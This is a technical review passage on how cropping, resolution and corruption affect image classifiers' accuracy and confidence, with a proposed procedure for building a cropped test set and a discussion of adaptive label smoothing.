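In the same study, Murray and colleagues separated the effect of cropping from that of resolution by training networks to detect signs of leprosy in whole video frames at 224 pixels, whole frames at 896 pixels, and crops around each animal. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on frames with a sick animal and the accuracy on frames without one.

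| Network | Whole frame, 224 | Whole frame, 896 | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.662 | 0.741 | 0.866 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.757 | 0.766 | 0.843 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.721 | 0.694 | 0.828 |

Higher resolution alone gave a smaller gain than cropping, and for one network it gave none. However, the networks in the last column had also trained on crops, so the result does not show how cropping affects a network trained on whole frames.

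### The crop in ordinary testing

Ordinary ImageNet tests resize the shorter side of every photograph to 256 pixels, then crop the photograph to its central 224 × 224 pixels. In the 400 × 400 picture, this removes a strip 25 pixels wide along every edge. The object at the left edge loses an eighth of its width, so its visible fraction is 0.875 before any deliberate cropping.

Long pictures lose much more. From a picture of 1,000 × 400 pixels, the procedure keeps only the middle 350 pixels of the width, so an object in the leftmost 325 disappears. Ahmad, Jafarzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Performance of Pre-Trained Networks by Matched Augmentation Distributions*, note that cropping harms ImageNet photographs that have the object off centre or are more than twice as long as they are wide. Their examples include animals with their heads and tails cut off.

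ImageNet-C has the same problem because its images are central crops. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) criticises it for adding noise to some crops that no longer contain the main object. A cropped test set should therefore start from the original photographs, and its baseline should show the whole picture. For a photograph that isn't square, this means shrinking the longer side to 224 pixels and filling the rest of the square with grey.

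### Why a crop can help

A crop can bring an object closer to the size at which the network learned to recognise it. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, compared the random crops used in training with the central crop used in testing. For a square photograph, the ratio of an object's apparent sizes is

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{256}{224}$$

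where $\sigma$ is the side of the training crop as a share of the photograph's side. If a training crop covers half the width, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the object appears only 57% as large in testing as in training. Averaged over the usual random crops, the ratio is about 0.80.

Touvron and colleagues then took a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel images and tested it on smaller and larger ones. Its accuracy was 65.4% at 128 pixels, 77.0% at 224, 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448. Enlarging the objects helped up to a point, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of object size, because a larger input also changes the statistics of the network's features.

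### The zoom study

Taesiri and colleagues tested how much classifiers could benefit from better framing. They resized each photograph to 36 sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each size, they divided the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and took a 224 × 224 crop around the centre of each cell, filling any missing area with black. This gave 36 × 9 = 324 versions of each photograph, some zoomed in and some zoomed out.

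A photograph counted as solved if the classifier labeled at least one version correctly. A second count used 36 of the most useful versions. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs solved.

| Model | Standard crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 95.1% | 97.2% |
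| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 94.2% | 96.8% |

The last two columns are upper limits, since only someone who knows the label can pick the crop that works. With 324 attempts, a classifier could also get the right label by chance. The study gives 32.4% as the score for random guessing, which assumes that no guess repeats a label. Independent guesses would include the right label for about 28% of photographs.

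Photographs with wrong labels provide a better test of whether a crop succeeds by luck. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, repeated the search on ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified in the standard crop. At least one crop produced the ImageNet label for 90% of the correctly labelled photographs, but also for 78% of the mislabelled ones. Guo suggests that some crops happen to show an object similar to the one the wrong label names. Finding one successful crop among 324 is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognised the object.

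Methods that do not need the correct label gain much less. When Taesiri and colleagues averaged ResNet-50's probabilities over zoomed-in crops, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.3%. When they used the most confident prediction from any crop, accuracy fell to 73.2%, so the most confident crop was often misleading.

Zooming to the centre needs no label either. On ImageNet-A, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Almost any new framing should help a little, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. CLIP's accuracy on the same set fell when the researchers zoomed in or out from the standard scale. They think CLIP needs some background to recognise an object.

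### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues used the same search to build a difficult test set, ImageNet-Hard. They ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on several ImageNet-style collections and kept only the images it misclassified in all 324 versions. They also included six types of corruption, which they applied to whole photographs to avoid losing objects, as happened in ImageNet-C. After people checked doubtful labels, 10,980 images remained. The best classifier in the study, which takes images 800 pixels wide, got 39.0% of them right.

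Many of the remaining images are hard because their labels are wrong. Guo found that 32% of the images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. The best of 103 classifiers scored 42.2% on the full set, and 55.5% when Guo added corrected answers from human annotators and two AI models. The original labels still counted as right, so 55.5% may be too high.

A test set made up of images that a model fails on will include mislabelled photographs as well as difficult ones. Anyone building a cropped test set should therefore choose the photographs before running a classifier on them.

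### Averaging ten crops

Some classifiers combine their predictions from several crops of each image. The usual method takes crops from the four corners and the centre, adds a mirror image of each, and averages the ten sets of probabilities. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that this would make predictions more stable under corruption. It made ResNet-50 more accurate, but its mean corruption error (mCE) improved no more than its accuracy did, so they concluded that ten-crop averaging does not noticeably add robustness.

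Averaging over crops can reduce accuracy. In Taesiri and colleagues' tests, ten crops raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.8% to 77.4%, but lowered it on ObjectNet from 36.2% to 29.9%. ObjectNet consists of phone photographs with the object usually near the centre, so the corner crops probably show mostly background. Averaging over random crops also helps on ImageNet. With 10 or 20 random crops, Ahmad and colleagues raised the accuracy of five ResNets by between 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points.

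The tester should score each crop in a cropped test set separately. Averaging across crops would let a good view of the object make up for a bad one, which would hide the effect the test is meant to measure.

### A procedure for making the set

1. **Choose photographs with boxes and reliable labels.** ReImageNet, a 2026 relabelling of the ImageNet validation set, has a box for every noticeable object. According to Guo, it shows that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong and that another 30% of photographs contain several labelled objects. Photographs with one correctly labelled object are the safest choice.
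2. **Fix the crop sizes in advance.** Srivastava and colleagues describe a square crop by its side as a share of the photograph's shorter side, for example 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In the 400 × 400 picture, 0.4 means a crop of 160 × 160 pixels.
3. **Sample positions.** Srivastava and colleagues tested every possible position in 500 photographs, which took about five minutes per photograph on eight graphics processors. A sample is enough to measure average accuracy. It should include equal numbers of crops from several ranges of visible fraction, because purely random crops would mostly miss a small object.
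4. **Record the geometry.** Each crop needs its coordinates, visible fraction, enlargement and the object's share of its area.
5. **Ask people what they see.** Each person should see only one crop of a given photograph, since a clear view would give away the answer to a poor one. Srivastava and colleagues showed pairs of similar crops to separate groups of 20 people for this kind of comparison. In the earlier human studies they describe, a crop counted as recognisable if at least half of the viewers named the object. As with strong corruptions, the choices should include "cannot tell".
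6. **Keep context-only crops apart.** These have a visible fraction of zero, so a correct answer shows that the classifier used the surroundings.

*Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) shows why the last step needs boxes. The study cut 20 × 20 pixel patches from the four corners and the centre of each test image and enlarged them to the network's input size. It treated the centre patch as a separate condition because that patch might show the object. A corner patch can also show part of a large object, but a tester with boxes can reject any crop that overlaps a box. People should still check the remaining crops for a shadow, a reflection or a second beagle that has no box.

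Crops from the same photograph are not independent tests. If a photograph shows a dog in an unusual pose, all of its crops may be difficult to classify. The margin of error should therefore be calculated by resampling whole photographs, not individual crops.

### Adding corruption to the crops

The order of cropping and corruption matters most for noise. Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise of severity 5, with a standard deviation of 0.38, to the 400 × 400 picture. Shrinking the whole picture to 224 pixels averages the noise down to a standard deviation of about 0.21, ignoring clipping. If the tester instead cuts out a 100 × 100 crop and enlarges it to 224, each noisy pixel spreads into a speck more than two pixels wide, so the same severity produces coarser and stronger noise in the crop than in the whole picture.

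Cropping and resizing first avoids this. Every image is then 224 pixels wide when the corruption function runs, so the noise has the same grain and strength for every crop size. Blurs are also consistent across crop sizes, because their radius is set in pixels. Contrast reduction still differs slightly between crops, because the average colour depends on what the crop keeps.

Resizing ImageNet-C's already corrupted images causes similar problems. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) used Tiny ImageNet-C for its 64-pixel models because shrinking the larger images could have changed the corruptions. But an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), found that results on corrupted 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

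Cropping before corrupting is the better default for comparing crop sizes, and it also suits cases when the edge of the camera's frame cuts off an object. Corrupting first is more realistic when software cuts an object out of a noisy frame and enlarges it. Testers who corrupt first should report the final noise strength at each crop size.

The crop must stay in the same place at every severity. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026), which uses real photographs, defines one crop per object on a reference image and keeps the same coordinates for three kinds of lighting and 288 exposure settings. If an object detector chose a new crop each time, poor lighting could change the framing as well as the image quality.

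### A grid of crops and severities

The full design is a grid, with the whole picture and each crop size as rows and the clean image and each severity as columns. The first row shows the effect of corruption alone and the first column the effect of cropping alone. Here is a small part of such a grid, with invented accuracies:

| View | No corruption | Noise, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.80 | 0.50 |
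| Crop, 0.4 of the shorter side | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Cropping alone lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.60, and noise alone lowers it to 0.50. If the losses simply added up, accuracy with both would be 0.30, so the actual 0.33 looks slightly better than expected. If the shares of accuracy kept (75% and 62.5%) multiplied instead, accuracy with both would be 0.375, and 0.33 would look worse than expected. Whether the two kinds of damage make each other worse depends on the calculation, so a report should give accuracy and mean confidence for all four conditions (unaltered, cropped, noisy, and both).

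The grid doesn't have to require much computation. With 500 photographs, four crop sizes, four positions per size, and 15 corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5, it has about 391,000 images, roughly a tenth of ImageNet-C. The controls for size and sharpness can be limited to one or two crop sizes.

People should also judge a sample of the images that are both cropped and corrupted, because someone may recognise a beagle from its ear in a clean crop, and a whole beagle through heavy noise, but not the ear through the same noise. Severity 5, which *SwordBench* omits even for uncropped images, may be too strong for small crops.

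## What cropping does to predictions and confidence

Moving the edge of a crop by a pixel or two can change a classifier's answer. A classifier can also be highly confident in its answer when people cannot find the object in the pixels it was given. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2021 and used networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet, so the rates below describe older models.

### The smallest crops people can recognise

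In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can still recognise. They showed people a picture of an object, then five reduced versions of it, each either 20% smaller or 20% lower in resolution. If at least half of the viewers named the object in a reduced version, the search continued from that version. It ended at a minimal image, which people recognise even though they recognise none of its five reduced versions.

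Recognition drops suddenly at this point. In examples from Ullman's lecture slides, *Minimal Images Class*, the share of people who name the object falls after a single reduction, from 0.93 to 0.03 in one case and from 0.88 to 0.14 in another. The average fall, known as the recognition gap, was 0.71. Computer vision programs had an average gap of only 0.14 on the same crops, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features that the programs lack.

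Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) object in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that the comparison was uneven, because the crops were the ones at which people's recognition drops. They repeated the search with scores from BagNet-33, a network that classifies images from patches of 33 × 33 pixels. At each step they kept the best-scoring crop, until the probability of the right label fell below 0.5. On the 2016 photographs, the network's average gap was 0.99. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

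A search like this always ends with the probability crossing 0.5, but the fall could be small, such as from 0.55 to 0.45. The size of the fall is therefore a real finding, although it comes from one unusual network.

### One- and two-pixel changes

Srivastava and colleagues tested how often such sudden changes occur in ordinary networks. They classified every square crop of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs, then compared each crop with others that were either shifted by one pixel or had sides two pixels shorter and stayed within the original crop's borders. A crop counted as fragile if at least one of these changes turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, and both directions were about equally common. An answer was right if the true label was among the five most probable, so these rates do not measure how often the top prediction changed.

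ResNet was the most fragile of the three networks. When the crop's side was 80% of the photograph's shorter side, shrinking the crop by two pixels could change the result for almost one crop in 50. For 20% crops, the paper gives two conflicting rates, one eight times higher, which would be about 16%, and the other almost two in 25, or 8%. When crops counted as fragile only if every possible two-pixel reduction changed the result, the rate was about one in 250.

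Small crops are more fragile partly because trimming the same number of pixels removes a larger share of their area. In a photograph of 500 × 375 pixels, a 20% crop is 75 pixels wide, and reducing its width and height by two pixels each removes 5.3% of its area. An 80% crop is 300 pixels wide and loses only 1.3%.

The researchers also showed people 40 pairs of crops for which a network's result had changed from one crop to the other. People's success rates differed by an average of 14.5 percentage points within a pair, while the network's confidence differed by 56 points. The researchers picked the pairs for their effect on the network, which biases the comparison toward a larger difference for the network. The 2016 comparison had the opposite bias.

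A further experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that the changing edges of the crop matter more than the object's position in it. Srivastava and colleagues enlarged a network's pooling regions, the areas within which it keeps only the strongest response to each feature, so that exact position would matter less. When they moved small images by one pixel on a black background, the predicted label changed in 75% of cases with small pooling regions but only 10% with large ones. When they instead moved the frame of a 12-pixel crop, large pooling regions reduced the number of fragile crops by only about 10%, leaving roughly 65% of crops fragile. Moving the frame adds new pixels along one edge and removes others along the opposite edge, which pooling cannot undo.

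### Small changes to the whole image

Answers can also change when nearly the whole photograph stays in view. Hendrycks and Dietterich published a companion to ImageNet-C called ImageNet-P, which consists of short sequences of more than 30 frames. In its translation sequences, the photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. In its scale sequences, the photograph's size changes in small steps. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the top prediction changes:

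$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x^{(i)}_j) \neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\bigr]$$

Here $m$ is the number of sequences, $n$ is the number of frames in each, and $f(x^{(i)}_j)$ is the prediction for frame $j$ of sequence $i$. The paper gives AlexNet's flip probabilities and the other networks' results as percentages of them, from which most of these values follow:

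| Network | Clean error (%) | Flips per translation step (%) | Flips per scale step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 11.0 | 23.5 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 5.7 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 4.8 | 11.3 |

ResNet-18 changes its answer at 15.6% of scale steps, or almost five times in 30 steps on average. More accurate networks are generally more stable, but under translation VGG-19 changes its answer slightly less often than ResNet-50, despite making more errors on clean images. Flip probability measures only how often the answer changes, so a network that kept giving the same wrong answer would have a flip probability of zero.

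Hendrycks and Dietterich left predicted probabilities out of the measure because networks differ in calibration. A change from "beagle" at 0.31 to "basset" at 0.32 therefore counts as much as a change between two answers at 0.95. In the first case, a user could tell from the low confidence that the answer is unreliable.

### When the true label loses probability

The sharp drops in the crop studies are also weaker evidence about confidence than they seem. Srivastava and colleagues' maps of "confidence" show the probability of the true label, and Funke and colleagues calculate their gap from the same quantity. A user, who does not know the true label, sees only the probability of the predicted one. The two can behave very differently, as in this invented example of a beagle crop before and after a small reduction:

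| Crop | Beagle | Basset | All other labels together | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Reduced, classifier A | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Reduced, classifier B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.56, spread thinly | 0.24 |

In both classifiers, the probability of the true label falls by 56 percentage points. Classifier B's confidence falls just as far, so a confidence threshold of 0.5 would catch the problem. Classifier A is now wrong with a confidence of 0.66 and would pass the same threshold. The reported drops do not show which case is more common.

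### Sharp drops and smooth averages

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, measured the probability assigned to the true label at 16 crop sizes, from 2 × 2 pixels to the full 32 × 32 image. They used greyscale images in ten classes and trained a separate network for each size. Each network scores every patch of its size in an image, keeps the highest score for each class, and turns those ten scores into probabilities.

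For 3,492 of the 5,000 test images, the true label's probability fell by more than 0.5 between two neighbouring patch sizes, which differ by only two pixels in width. Each image's largest drop averaged 0.62, and colour images gave almost the same result. The method may explain some of this, because each patch size has its own separately trained network, and two such networks would disagree about some images even on patches of the same size.

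Average accuracy, by contrast, changed smoothly with patch size, because the drop came at a different size for each image. Suppose the true label's probability in every image jumps from $p_{\text{low}}$ to $p_{\text{high}}$ at some critical size. If $F(s)$ is the share of images whose critical size is at most $s$, the average probability is

$$\bar{p}(s) = p_{\text{low}} + (p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}})\,F(s)$$

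If the confidence for each of ten images jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at a different crop size, the average rises by only 0.08 at each jump. A graph of the average would show a gradual change, even though each image's confidence changes abruptly. Testers should therefore plot the confidence for some individual images alongside the average.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum also warn that probabilities can be misleadingly high on small patches. Their networks learned mainly from the most informative patch in each image, so their scores for other patches are arbitrary. The softmax makes this worse because it depends only on the differences between scores. If a patch of plain fur scores −5 for "cat" and −9 for each of the other nine classes, all ten scores are low, but the probability of "cat" is 0.86.

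To correct for this, they replaced the wrong classes' scores with the highest values that wrong classes typically reach anywhere in an image. If the replacement score were −2 in the example, the probability of "cat" would be below 0.01. With the correction, they found an average of 51.5 minimal patches per image. A minimal patch gives the true label a probability above 0.5, but none of the nine slightly smaller patches inside it does. On average, the highest probability among those nine was 0.64 lower than the minimal patch's.

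People usually could not recognise the smallest of these patches. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum attribute this difference between people and the classifier to the small number of classes. A curve that distinguishes a frog from nine other classes may be far too little for a person to recognise the frog when the answer could be any object.

### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) searched for the fewest pixels that keep a network confident. Their method hides pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least. The pixels that stay longest are the most useful to the network. The result is a small set $S$ for which

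$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

where $x_S$ is the image with everything outside $S$ hidden, $f_c$ is the probability of the originally predicted class, and $\tau$ is the required confidence. On CIFAR-10, several networks needed fewer than 5% of the pixels, on average, to reach a confidence of 0.99.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on full CIFAR-10 images.

| Pixels shown | Accuracy |
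|---|---|
| All | 95.2% |
| 5% chosen by the search | 94.8% |
| 5% chosen at random | 10.1% |

The network's average confidence was slightly higher on the chosen 5% of pixels than on the full images. Four people who looked at similar sets named the right class only 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach a confidence of 0.9. The researchers hid pixels in batches because searching one pixel at a time would take too long on larger images. Many of the remaining pixels were near the edges of the photograph, outside the object. For "pizza" they traced the plate and the table, for "giant panda" they included bamboo, and for "traffic light" they were in the sky.

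These sets of pixels are very different from ordinary crops. A 32 × 32 image contains 11,440 square crops, but there are more than 10^86 ways to choose 5% of its pixels, and the search uses the network's own confidence to choose among them. The chosen pixels also suit one particular network. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet-18's pixels to another ResNet-18 trained in the same way, accuracy was only 25.8%. The experiment shows that a confidence of 0.99 does not prove that the object is visible, but it does not measure how often an ordinary crop produces a confident answer.

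The chosen pixels do, however, contain information that a new network can learn from. Carter and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks on only the chosen 5% of each training image, and these networks correctly classified 95.0% of test images reduced in the same way. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for one trained on full images. Some of this information may come from the selection itself, because the search tends to keep pixels that support the first network's predicted class, so their positions alone could indicate the class.

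Even randomly chosen pixels contain useful information. A ResNet-18 trained on random selections of 5% of the pixels reached 51.3% accuracy, five times the rate for guessing. The 10.1% accuracy in the table must therefore be due at least partly to the unfamiliar look of the images. As with strong corruptions, low accuracy on a crop does not prove that the useful information has been removed.

### How a lawn becomes a confident "dog"

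A crop that shows only lawn can also lead to a confident answer, without any search for suitable pixels. Random training crops keep the photograph's label even when they miss the object, so a classifier learns which labels tend to go with which backgrounds. By Bayes' rule, the best probability for "dog" on such a crop is

$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{lawn}) = \frac{P(\text{lawn} \mid \text{dog})\,P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{lawn})}$$

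Suppose dogs make up 10% of the training photographs, and a random background crop shows lawn in 40% of dog photographs but 2% of the others. Lawn crops from dog photographs are 4% of all background crops, and lawn crops from other photographs are 1.8%. The best probability to give "dog" for a lawn crop is therefore 4/5.8, or 0.69. ImageNet divides dogs into breeds, so a classifier with ImageNet's labels would have to split that 0.69 among the breeds.

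Background evidence can also hide how much a crop has removed. If a clearly visible dog multiplies the odds of "dog" by 200, the probability of "dog" for the whole photograph is 0.998. Half a dog might multiply the odds by only 20, but on the lawn the probability would still be 0.98. On a neutral background, where the odds start at 1 to 9, it would be 0.69 for the same half dog.

Srivastava and colleagues found signs that networks use backgrounds in this way. In six photographs from the 2016 human study, they compared crops a network could barely classify with crops people could barely recognise. People's crops centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, while the network's crops showed mostly background. The two sets of locations overlapped by less than 6% in every photograph.

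### Is context fair evidence?

The argument for using context is that it predicts the label. Carter and colleagues themselves call the patterns they found "valid statistical patterns of the benchmark". People use context too. The researchers suggest that people shown the reduced images beat chance by using cues such as blue sky, which makes an aeroplane, a ship or a bird more likely. Confidence based on context can be calibrated against the photographs' labels, and a classifier that ignored the lawn around a dog would do worse when the dog is partly out of the frame.

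Critics answer that the link between lawns and dogs may hold only in a particular collection of photographs. Carter and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the pictures. It did well on its test data because dermatologists had placed the rulers beside growths they already suspected. In a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler, it could confidently classify harmless moles as cancer.

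They also found that classifiers reached the same confidence with fewer pixels on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. They take this as a sign that relying on a few uninformative pixels causes errors in practice. But this is only a correlation, and some other property of difficult images could explain both the errors and the smaller number of pixels.

Tests with noise or fog cannot settle the question, because they leave the object in its usual background. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 networks trained and tested on 5% of each image's pixels had an accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 75.1% for networks that used full images.

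The test that would separate the two positions has to break the link between object and background. The table shows what could happen to the classifier from the lawn example on three sets of lawn-only crops, with invented numbers:

| Source of the crops | Share from pictures with a dog | Confidence in "dog" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs from the same collection | 69% | 0.69 | 0.00 |
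| Photographs in which dogs are no more common on lawns than elsewhere | 10% | 0.69 | +0.59 |
| A fixed camera facing a lawn | 2% | 0.69 | +0.67 |

Both sides expect good calibration in the first row. The second row tests the critics' claim. If confidence stays at 0.69 when the link is absent, the classifier has learned a fact about its training collection that does not hold outside it.

A tester can run the same comparison on visible objects by pasting dogs onto beaches or roads. Pasting leaves unnatural edges, so the tester should also paste some dogs onto a different lawn as a control. If confidence and accuracy fall only on the beaches and roads, the background caused the drop. According to Carter and colleagues, earlier work found classifiers fragile when researchers transplanted objects from one image into another.

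Whether a classifier should rely on context depends on where it will be used. Context is useful evidence when sorting a photo library that resembles the training collection. But it doesn't help detect a dog in images from a fixed camera, because every frame shows the same lawn whether or not a dog is there.

### Recent models and partly visible objects

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested newer kinds of model on partly visible objects, but they mostly measured only accuracy. *TDBench* (2025) tested vision-language models with questions about objects in aerial images, moving a square crop until the frame cut off part of the object. The crop's area was fixed at 25, 50 or 100 times that of the object's box, so the magnification did not change with the visible fraction. Four models stayed at least 90% accurate until only about 60% of the object was visible, or about 70% with the largest crops,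 and their accuracy fell quickly below that point.

In a separate test, *TDBench* cropped images more and more tightly around small objects. Accuracy rose, then fell. GPT-4o did best when the object filled 0.8% of the crop, and open models did best at 2% to 4%. All the models got worse above 6%, which *TDBench* attributes to lower resolution and lost context.

Accuracy depends on the pattern of the missing areas as well as their size. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) covered parts of vehicle photographs with solid black areas, bars, a grid, or scattered snow and rain. The most accurate of four models got 81.0% of uncovered images right. On a scale that summarises accuracy as more of the image is covered, it scored 77% to 81% for the solid patterns but 60% and 62% for snow and rain. The other three models also did worse with scattered cover. A crop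 removes solid areas, so results for scattered cover may exaggerate the harm from cropping.

Newer training methods may help too. *LAION-C* suggests, but does not test, that some models cope well with covered objects because they learned to fill in hidden parts of images during training.

None of these studies plots a classifier's confidence against the visible fraction. The closest measurement comes from object detectors, which search an image for a named object and return a box with a confidence score. Yuanzhi He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, placed 3 to 12 food items between a simulated camera and a target such as a soup can. The target was classed as visible if the simulator counted at least 40 of its pixels in view. The table shows the results for three detectors, whose confidence scales are not comparable. OWLv2 and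 SAM 3 were tested on separate layouts of the same kind.

| Items in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the target visible | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Confidence, Grounding DINO | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Confidence, OWLv2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Confidence, SAM 3 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Grounding DINO's confidence did not change when other items hid the target, while the other two detectors' confidence fell. With 12 items in the way, none of the three detectors placed its box or outline on the target, and Grounding DINO's boxes landed on similar items nearby. When the items formed a ring around the target but left it visible, the share of scenes in which Grounding DINO reported the target fell to about 40%, so clutter lowered its confidence more than hiding the target did.

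In real videos, Grounding DINO's average confidence fell from 0.73 for fully visible objects to 0.53 when less than 30% of an object's usual area was in view. It still drew a box for the object in 99% of those 138 frames, but 94% of these boxes missed it. Some of the lost area may have been due to objects moving away from the camera rather than behind something.

If a crop shows a quarter of one beagle and all of another, high confidence in "beagle" is correct because the second dog is fully visible. This is another reason to test on photographs with only one labelled object.

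For vision-language models, a tester can go further than a context-only crop and remove the image altogether. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the term "mirage" for an answer that appears to describe an image when the model has received only the question, and compares each model's answers with and without the image. If a model gives the same answer with the same confidence both times, that confidence cannot have come from the crop.

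## Training confidence to follow what is visible

One reason classifiers can be confident about crops that hide the object is that random training crops keep the photograph's full label, however little of the object remains. Some newer methods lower the target probability when a crop shows less, so that the network learns to be less certain. These methods differ in how they measure the amount a crop shows, and each gives some crops the wrong target.

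### Full labels on empty crops

Classifiers are usually trained with a hard label, which sets the target for the right class to 1. The loss for a crop is then $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the right class. This loss keeps falling until $p_y$ reaches 1, whether the crop shows a beagle or only the lawn behind it.

Yun and colleagues estimate that 8% of random crops miss the object. At that rate, a network that trains for 300 passes sees about 24 crops of an average photograph that don't show its object. If such a crop shows only lawn, similar lawns in photographs with other labels limit the network's confidence to some extent. But a large network can memorise individual photographs, and then it can become nearly certain about each one.

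Leaving out small crops would help, but including them makes networks more accurate when training is long. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet with different minimum crop sizes. After 30 passes through the training data, accuracy was 69.7% with a minimum of 25% of the photograph's area and 67.1% with a minimum of 2.5%. After 300 passes, the smaller minimum gave higher accuracy, 79.8% compared with 78.9%.

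Chou also found that two popular libraries draw different crops from the same settings. With the minimum crop size set to 5% of the photograph, about 5% of PyTorch's crops cover less than a tenth of it. TensorFlow's formula implies about 12%, so its users train on more crops that are likely to miss the object.

Takahashi, Matsubara and Uehara (2018) instead see these crops as useful. In *Data Augmentation using Random Image Cropping and Patching for Deep CNNs*, they join crops from four photographs into one training image and divide the label among the four classes in proportion to the area each crop covers. They argue that a patch without an object improves the network, because the network learns from it how the class relates to its background.

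### Targets equal to the object's share of the crop

Krothapalli and Abbott (2020), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, want the opposite, because they consider dependence on context harmful where safety matters. Their method, adaptive label smoothing, sets the target for the right class to the share of the crop that the object fills. If the visible part of the object's box measures $w \times h$ pixels, the crop $W \times H$, and there are $K$ classes, the targets are

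$$t_{\text{right}} = \frac{wh}{WH}, \qquad t_{\text{other}} = \frac{1 - t_{\text{right}}}{K-1}$$

For an ImageNet object that fills 30% of the crop, the right class has a target of 0.30 and each of the other 999 classes has 0.70/999, or about 0.0007. The loss is $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$, which is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the targets. If the probability of the right class rises from 0.30 to 0.95, the loss rises from 5.45 to 6.95. With a hard label, the same change would lower the loss from 1.20 to 0.05.

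To test the method, Krothapalli and Abbott covered the objects in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a plain average colour, leaving only the context visible. They compared four ways of labelling the training images, including CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and divides the label between the two classes by area.

| Training labels | Accuracy without the object | Mean confidence without the object |
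|---|---|---|
| Hard | 6.3% | 0.298 |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 6.2% | 0.206 |
| CutMix | 9.2% | 0.201 |
| Adaptive label smoothing | 4.7% | 0.019 |

On photographs with the object removed, adaptive smoothing gave confidence about ten times lower than ordinary smoothing or CutMix did, and more than 15 times lower than hard labels did. The adaptive network was also less confident on complete photographs, with a mean of 0.48 compared with roughly 0.8 for the hard-label network, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Removing the object reduced the adaptive network's confidence by a factor of 25 and the hard-label network's by a factor of less than three.

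The next table shows results on complete photographs for ResNet-50 networks that all trained on the same 528,000 images. The last row shows a compromise that weights the adaptive targets at 25% and the hard labels at 75%.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.0% | 0.766 | 0.088 | 1.45 |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 68.7% | 0.647 | 0.051 | 1.45 |
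| CutMix | 69.8% | 0.704 | 0.032 | 1.33 |
| Adaptive label smoothing | 64.8% | 0.478 | 0.186 | 2.18 |
| Adaptive, 25% weight | 68.4% | 0.645 | 0.059 | 1.48 |

Adaptive smoothing lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points and more than doubled the expected calibration error (ECE). The hard-label network was overconfident by about 0.09, while the adaptive one was underconfident by 0.17. The compromise avoids the loss of accuracy, but it gives a crop that shows only lawn a target of 0.75 for "beagle", so most of the original problem returns.

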